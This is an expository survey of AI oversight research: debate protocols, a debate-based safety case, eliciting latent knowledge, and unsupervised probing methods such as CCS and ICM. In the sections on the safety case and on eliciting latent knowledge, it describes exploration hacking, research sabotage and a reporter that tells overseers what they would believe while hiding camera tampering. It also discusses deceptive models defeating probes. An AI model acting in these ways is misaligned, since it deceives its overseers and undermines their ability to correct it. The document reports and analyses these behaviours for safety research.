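Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence. Both debaters then show their strongest evidence first, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and there is a single optimal answer. That answer may still be wrong if one side's evidence is concentrated in fewer, stronger clues. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that C caused a fault. Five clues each double the odds that it did, one divides them by eight, and another halves them. Together they make the odds 32/16, a probability of 67%. If each debater can show only two clues, the odds are 4/16 and the judge ends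 up 20% sure. With five turns each, the debater arguing against C runs out of clues, and the judge reaches 67%.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that the overseer reverse the order of speaking, since a large change in the result means the debate is probably far from the truth. The digit experiment fits this. In the four-pixel game, making the liar commit cut the benefit of moving second from 17 points to 3, and the honest program won far more often. But a debate can be far from the truth even when the order makes no difference, as in the example of the 12 tests, where the answer is badly wrong.

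The guarantee in this model does not depend on truth being a focal point, but it requires debates long enough to cover the relevant facts and a judge who reasons correctly about what she sees. The judge also fails to account for the facts having been chosen to persuade her. Kovařík and Carey note that their model omits broad claims that an opponent can later show to be inconsistent, and that allowing such claims should help honesty.

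### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters in that model know every relevant fact. Real systems may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. Alice can argue that such a number is prime by dividing its possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can only guess which, and he loses if he guesses wrong.

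Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also turned up in debate experiments with people. It contradicts the central claim of debate directly, since both players know the truth and the lie is still easier to tell than to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

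1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability.
4. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She breaks that claim down in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. She earns reward if Bob's new figures show that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she said.
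6. The claims shrink until the judge can decide one directly, and her decision settles the last payment.

In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she earns nothing. If the number were prime and Bob gave the same figures, every claim would be true and she would gain 0.1 each time. An honest Alice therefore earns more on average than an obfuscating one, even though Bob never finds the factor.

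The gain is only 0.1 because a dishonest Bob can spread his error over ten claims. The protocol therefore multiplies the stakes in each round by a factor ρ, which measures how easily small errors in the parts overturn the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A chain of ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast fragile arguments like this with the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. Removing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

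The main theorem for training concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob gives his best response. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, so the guarantee does not depend on which one the players reach.

The theorem's conditions are strict. A 95% guarantee requires an ε of 1%. If ρ is 4 and Alice breaks her argument down over three levels, she may lack the answer to some smaller claim on at most about one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to unstable arguments, and the players must be within an equally small margin of their best possible payoffs. The proof also bounds how much more computation Bob may need than Alice. This bound includes a factor that grows quickly with the number of claims per round, from 32,768 for five claims to more than a billion for ten. Real systems might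 need far less, but nobody has shown this.

If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. The engineer loses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one. If a system tells the engineer that a large change to the program is safe, the estimator can doubt the tests without finding a bug. The first system then has to supply enough tests that no single one matters much. Mathematical proofs are harder, because one wrong step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those steps to proof-checking software.

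The definition of stability in an earlier preprint left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem counts an answer as correct if a complete check, using the judge's own verdict on every smallest step, would support it. With the judge from the prime-counting debate, who accepts 341 as prime, 171 would count as the correct total.

### What a safety case would still need

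A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. They wrote it with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the correction to its main theorem. It rests on four claims:

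- Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, one where neither debater could do better with any other strategy.
- In every such equilibrium, the system is wrong on only a small share of questions.
- The error rate stays low in use, because training through debate continues.
- The setting is one where a few errors can't do serious damage.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so in the terms used here, they are arguing that the system's answers are true. They don't have to show that the system's beliefs are accurate, but their argument depends more on the judge.

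A theorem about every global equilibrium of a debate game doesn't apply to a system that training has left somewhere else. Training might stop at a point where small changes don't help either debater but a large change would. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The researchers say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main danger, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to let a trusted model make many attempts at the same task and use its best results to estimate how much reward the trained system is passing up.

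The second claim is that a debate should reach the same answer as an ideal process that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a human to judge every branch, with far less work. But the ideal process would be wrong wherever people are wrong in a consistent direction. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but shared misconceptions won't. Debaters could also define a word differently in different branches, so that each branch looks sound but the whole argument isn't.

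For especially important documents, Buhl and colleagues propose running the debate several times and accepting the document only if it passes every time. If a flawed document had a 5% chance of passing each debate and the errors were independent, it would pass three debates about once in 8,000 attempts. But a document with a flaw that the judge can't recognise would pass all three. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch today.

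### Assuming the best equilibrium

Other models of debate simply assume that the players reach a good equilibrium. In Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, two people disagree about several propositions and exchange arguments that rule out some combinations of beliefs. Each wants true beliefs but dislikes changing their mind, so a player's payoff is

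w × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of mind)

where w is how much the player cares about the truth. Players can also refuse to debate.

With three propositions, fairly long debates and a w of 9.5, the model has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, both keep challenging their own beliefs, and in the other, both refuse to talk and stay as accurate as a coin toss. When a game has several equilibria, Handfield and colleagues imagine an "epistemic planner" who steers the players to the one best for finding the truth. They call this an "obvious idealization" and also check what happens if the planner maximises the players' payoffs instead.

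Even with this help, players who care more about the truth sometimes end up with less accurate beliefs. For some values of w, the players have to randomise between strategies in equilibrium. To keep the other player indifferent between those strategies, each must frustrate the other, and must do so more when the other cares more about the truth.

This model has no judge and its payoffs aren't zero-sum, so it doesn't describe a way to supervise AI systems. But its planner fills the role that the focal point argument gives to truth, and an overseer has no such planner. If an overseer rewards two systems partly for avoiding trouble, such as having to retract an answer, she gives them a similar reason not to point out each other's mistakes.

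### Whether honest debaters have an advantage

Even with theorems in favor of debate, an overseer needs true answers to beat false ones in front of a real judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence that they can. Two copies of a language model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions.

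| How the judge decided | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. This helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, and the judges became more accurate, whereas a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate. Making a model more persuasive is therefore less dangerous when an opponent can reply, which supports keeping debate adversarial.

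The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that debate had the same advantage over consultancy across three studies, including this one, and that human judges often erred because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. Consultancy would have done better if the consultant had usually argued for the right answer, so the size of debate's advantage depends partly on how often the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong one.

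Khan and colleagues assigned the sides, so their results measure q but don't show which side debaters would choose. The debaters also had more information than the judge, because they had read the story and the judge hadn't. Buhl and colleagues note that debate hasn't so far produced the same gains in experiments where debaters know little or nothing that the judge doesn't. Those experiments are closer to the case of an AI system that understands a program better than the engineer does, even though both can read every line.

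In these studies, "lying" means defending an incorrect answer, whatever the model believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to the meaning of honesty used here. The researchers chose subjective questions, measured each model's beliefs, and then described a judge with conflicting views. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But in pairwise comparisons of other arguments, those that went against the model's beliefs were rated higher for quality. A judge who rewards arguments that look good might therefore favour the dishonest side, even if honest debaters are better at changing minds.

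When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the judge's view over their own. In the full game, where debaters choose their answers, a system that expects the judge to prefer her own opinion might abandon an honest answer that would have won. Training could correct this if honest answers do win more often, but the study didn't test that. It also found a strong bias towards whoever spoke second, which Kovařík and Carey would take as a sign of trouble.

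The newest experiments suggest that the effect of debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges and more than 40 with language models as judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The experiments accounted for each judge's prior beliefs, because debate can look more useful than it is when the judge already knows the answer. Debate helped people correct themselves, especially those who were less confident. It brought no comparable gain for the weaker language models in most settings, and its effects on them ranged from significant improvements to declines in accuracy.

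These results matter for most proposals, which rely on replacing human judges with small trusted models because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues expected such a model to need less skill than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If the model's accuracy falls after hearing a debate, training on its verdicts could teach both debaters to give the same false answer. The engineer would have to test her judge on questions like the ones she means to ask, against debaters who are trying to fool it.

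## Methods that reward consistency

Some methods use neither a judge, as debate does, nor an answer key. They search a model's answers, or the numbers inside the model, for a consistent set of answers and treat that set as what the model knows. These methods rely more than any others on premise 4, that a truthful player has no made-up story to keep consistent, because they have no other way to tell truth from falsehood.

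Methods that reward consistency can fail because true answers aren't the only ones that fit together. The overseer's beliefs also fit together fairly well, and a capable AI system can predict them, so it could answer with them instead of the truth.

### A system that reports what the overseer would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions. The system then takes the actions whose predicted video looks best to a person. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part, the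 reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as clumsy tampering that anyone would notice. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that answer. They disagree only when a person would be fooled. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that it's gone and the human simulator reports that it's safe.

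Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose the engineer trains a reporter on 1,000 past faults and mislabels the cause of 20. A direct translator that reports every cause correctly matches 980 of her labels, while a human simulator that copies her reasoning matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume perfect labels. With perfect labels, the two reporters score the same in training, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce.

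Consistency doesn't separate honest systems from human simulators. A human simulator's answers are as consistent as the beliefs of the person it imitates. Two human simulators with different predictors would also agree with each other because both imitate the same person, possibly even on questions where two honest systems might disagree.

### Trying to make the honest reporter easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would count against the human simulator during training even though the simulator fits the labels. They rejected a penalty if they could describe one plausible case in which it fails. This test is strict, so a rejected penalty might still work in practice.

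One idea is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. But the direct translator grows with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends only on the person. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters, and the translator takes 1 million when the predictor represents the world as solid objects. If the translator needs ten times as many parameters for each finer level of physics, it is as large as the simulator when the predictor represents molecules, and ten times as large when the predictor represents atoms.

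Penalising computation time looks better at first, because the human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up an answer could take a long time, and the person's reasoning about the training questions might be quick to imitate. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this idea than about the others, because well-chosen hard training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

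Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished its work. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait to find out whether a person would notice. The proposal fails if the thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. What a person will believe is then settled before the theft, so a reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it knows a person will believe so can finish first.

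The last penalty uses consistency across questions. The overseer asks about many situations at once and looks for patterns in the answers. If a reporter mentions tampering when the camera catches it, but not in an almost identical situation where the camera misses it, the reporter is probably a human simulator. The engineer could likewise compare a system's answers about similar faults.

If training rewards consistency, a dishonest reporter has to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They also suspect that it can take little computation, since it depends mostly on what a person would notice and much less on how complicated the predictor is. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and some consistency check might still make honesty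 the easier strategy.

A later idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit what a person sees. The overseer would learn nothing about the diamond from this variation.

### Contrast-consistent search

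In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels. They argued that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, an overseer could find what a model knows by looking inside it for a feature with those properties.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. It works in four steps:

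1. For each yes-or-no question, write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't drown out everything else.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call the probability p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
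4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures inconsistency, which is how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation are from adding up to 1. The second measures indecision. Without it, a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement and be perfectly consistent. The table gives the loss for different answers to "Did change C cause the fault?"

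| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss can reach zero whether a probe answers a firm "yes" or a firm "no", so it can't detect a probe that has swapped true and false. Burns and colleagues handled this by reporting the accuracy of whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They also suggested a way to tell the two labellings apart without one, using statements joined by "and". "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but a probe that has swapped true and false will call "A and B" true whenever it calls either part true.

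Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So on these questions, CCS could recover correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

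### Why any feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection to truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. Then the loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

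The property could be whether the engineer's colleague Alice believes that the answer is "yes". If Alice thinks that C caused the fault, the probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no", and otherwise it gives the reverse. Her opinion flips under negation just as the truth does. A probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words is also consistent. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all with a loss of zero, but only one set is correct. This resembles the agreement game at the start, in which every answer sheet was an equilibrium.

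A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers while keeping the same loss. Together, the theorems show that when CCS does find the truth, the consistency requirement can't be the whole reason. Neither shows that training would find a probe that gives arbitrary answers, or that a probe as simple as the one in CCS could give them.

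Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the method finds. They also tested two standard techniques for finding patterns in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which ignore consistency. Most of the results they highlight come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

In one test, the models read film reviews, and unsupervised methods had to tell the positive reviews from the negative ones. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart instead, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

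A more realistic test replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, then gave a randomly chosen opinion as her view of the review. The probes predicted Alice's view regardless of the review's content. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view emphatically.

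Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might not represent Alice's beliefs. The prompt ended with the model's supposed answer, "positive" or "negative", and a probe could score just as well by detecting whether that word matched the one in Alice's opinion. Either way, the probes had found something other than the review's sentiment.

In a third test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the text in question, but the examples showed her answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned to give her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. PCA and k-means were much less affected.

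The methods also depended on wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to answer literally or attributed the answers to a careful professor. A method that reads off the model's knowledge shouldn't need such prompts. CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would, and Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The consistency requirement therefore seems to contribute little, and most of the methods' effectiveness seems to come from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question.

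Burns has answered this kind of objection by arguing that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. More consistency requirements would rule out "Banana" but probably not these beliefs.

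### Labels that predict one another

CCS requires only that each answer be consistent with its own negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which adds a stronger requirement, that answers to different questions help predict each other. ICM resembles peer prediction, except that a single model supplies all the answers and judges how well they predict one another.

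ICM starts with a set of unlabelled claims and looks for the best way to mark each one true or false. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the model estimates the probability of each label given all the other labeled claims, and the method sums the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions, and the researchers start with a value of 50.

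Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table shows four ways to label the claims, with made-up probabilities that the model might assign to each label given the other three.

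| True claims | Probability of each label | Contradictory pairs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −102 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 0.95 | 2 | −12 |

Marking claims 1 and 4 true scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness explains both labels. Marking 1 and 3 true reverses every label and is as free of contradictions as the correct labelling. It scores lower only because the model has already learned a meaning for "harmless". As with the codes in peer prediction, ordinary meaning distinguishes the correct labelling from the reversed one.

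The last row shows a weakness in the score. Labels that are all the same are very easy to predict, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search removes them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
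3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last rule lets the search recover from a bad start. It accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 1. On average, the method needed two to four steps per claim. The researchers then used the final labels to train the model.

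### What mutual predictability recovered

The table gives the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels, models trained on labels supplied with the data, and the best CCS probe.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
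| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

For Alpaca, the supplied labels came from single human annotators, and for the other tasks they were correct answers. Without any training or examples, the models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks. Wen and colleagues were so suspicious of the results that they deleted the correct labels from the data and reran the method. One of them also replicated the findings independently with a different model and different code.

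The TruthfulQA score is the most encouraging for anyone worried about shared misconceptions. The model mostly used truth as the concept that ties the labels together, though it had read many popular errors and could have used "what people commonly believe" instead. But corrections to these errors also appear in human writing, so the result is weak evidence about errors that nobody has corrected yet.

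The initial labels mattered less than they might in training by peer prediction, where a system that starts with wrong answers and learns in small steps can get stuck. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search could revise them. Removing the check for contradictions also made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the method then nearly always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's performance.

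Wen and colleagues found that models did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with labels to which they had added random errors at the same rate, so ICM's errors are not random. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably fit in with its correct answers, and an overseer won't find them by looking for labels that seem out of place.

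Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM, which can only bring out what a model has already learned, to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained a reward model on those labels to score the assistant's answers during training. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These results came from a different Anthropic reward model. The reward model trained on ICM's labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, partly because of two difficult sets of questions on which most reward models did little better than guessing.

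### Concepts the method can't find

Wen and colleagues designed one task to defeat their method, ICM. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and collected pairs of poems in which only the one that person would prefer mentioned it. When the model had to pick the better poem, ICM did no better than guessing. The model doesn't associate the sun with good poetry, so labels based on the sun weren't the ones that best predicted each other. The researchers conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the model, meaning that the model already treats it as a natural way to sort the examples.

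*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why mathematically. It treats ICM, debate and related techniques as ways to maximise coherence, the probability that the model assigns to all its answers jointly. In information theory, an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to describe, and less likely events take more. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that takes the fewest bits to describe under the pretrained model. Calling these methods unsupervised is slightly misleading, since the pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of human text. If the set of answers with the shortest description includes a common mistake, maximising coherence will keep the mistake.

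### When something else is more prominent than truth

Burns and Wen used questions with few features that could compete with the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built questions that had such features. They tested CCS, PCA and a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples, guided by its previous labels. Earlier work had found the substitute's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on easy questions with known answers (here, which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that it will work on harder ones.

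Each question in one set paired a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The researchers then altered the prompt or a randomly chosen solution in one of three ways, none of which depended on which solution was correct.

| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
| --- | --- |
| A professor agrees with one solution | Accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Accuracy stays within 5 points |
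| One solution is in the past or future tense | Accuracy stays within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it stands out most to the model. It is also the closest to the problem an overseer faces, since her own opinion can easily slip into a question. The experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and such distractions might affect larger models less.

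Stating the question clearly didn't solve the problem. Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and for whether it leaned left or right. Every method found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but when the prompt asked about accuracy, all except one group of combined PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely. On comments from news sites, nearly all the methods tracked whether a comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

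*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) was an earlier attempt to repair CCS. It starts from the same objection, that the most prominent remaining feature may not be the knowledge CCS is meant to find. The method groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average, so that a feature shared by a whole group has less influence. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from this when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

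They also tested what happens when nearly all the examples are of one kind, as they would be if an overseer were searching for rare sabotage. The task was to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with the model of 8 billion. More surprisingly, in mathematics some probes worked as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, but much worse when trained only on correct ones.

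In the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give firm verdicts on the mathematics and verdicts near the middle on the opinions. Their measure approaches 100% for a method that does this, and equals 50% for one that spreads its verdicts equally widely over both. All the methods scored below 60%, including some that were good at the mathematics. An overseer who saw only a firm verdict could not tell that the question had no correct answer.

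Combining several probes, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped in some of these tests but wasn't reliable. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as ICM can, and some of their mixtures were unrealistic. They also assumed the model wasn't trying to interfere, so these methods would probably do worse against a deceptive model than their results suggest.

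### Questions nobody can check

These results support the claim that the methods find whatever consistent concept is most prominent in the model. That concept is often truth on ordinary questions with a clear answer and no strong distraction. This is narrower than the argument that consistent answers converge on truth.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests why truth might be prominent so often. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 arithmetic problems, each of which appears with a right answer and a wrong one, and that storing a rule takes 200 bits while memorising one answer takes 10. If the wrong answers are random, the model needs 10,000 bits to memorise them and only 200 for the rule that produces the right ones. If all the wrong answers come from a single mistaken rule, each set takes 200 bits, and compression doesn't favour the truth. This would explain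 why scattered errors do little harm while a coherent misconception does a lot. But it also predicts that a more complicated wrong rule should lose by more, and the study found no such effect. The paper presents the idea as a motivation and doesn't claim to have measured it.

The evidence about questions beyond human knowledge is much thinner. The best comes from the task of telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and ICM reached 80%, so an overseer can get better answers from a model than she could give herself. This task is too hard for most people to do well, but it isn't beyond human knowledge, because anyone can understand the question and the bloggers had reported their own gender. The Claude experiment comes closer to real use, but it concerned preferences that people could already label.

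Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be different in kind, because a model might understand a system through concepts that people don't have. Nothing in the model would then correspond neatly to the overseer's question. Answering truthfully would require a complicated translation, while predicting her conclusion might remain simple. Since the methods described here favour simple, prominent answers, they could select her beliefs over the truth in the cases where those beliefs are least reliable.

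Tests on questions with known answers can't fully rule this out, because on those questions the truth matches what a well-informed person believes. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. For example, if an overseer used one of these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people can't see, she might not learn that it had failed until something had gone badly wrong.

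The engineer can at least test for the distractions she can think of. She could take faults whose causes she knows, add a randomly chosen opinion to each question, present it as her own, and see whether the method's answers follow the opinion or the cause. A method that follows the opinion shouldn't be trusted elsewhere. One that passes might still follow an assumption she never thought to vary.

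*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes teaching a model how evaluators of different quality would judge its answers. Users then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it has seen. Christiano and colleagues had already raised a difficulty with the related idea of giving the people who label answers more and more help. Each improvement rules out a reporter that imitates the less informed person, but not a reporter that imitates the better informed person. A model that has learned how a range of evaluators judge answers could likewise extrapolate to what an excellent human evaluator would conclude from the video, and still say that the diamond is safe.
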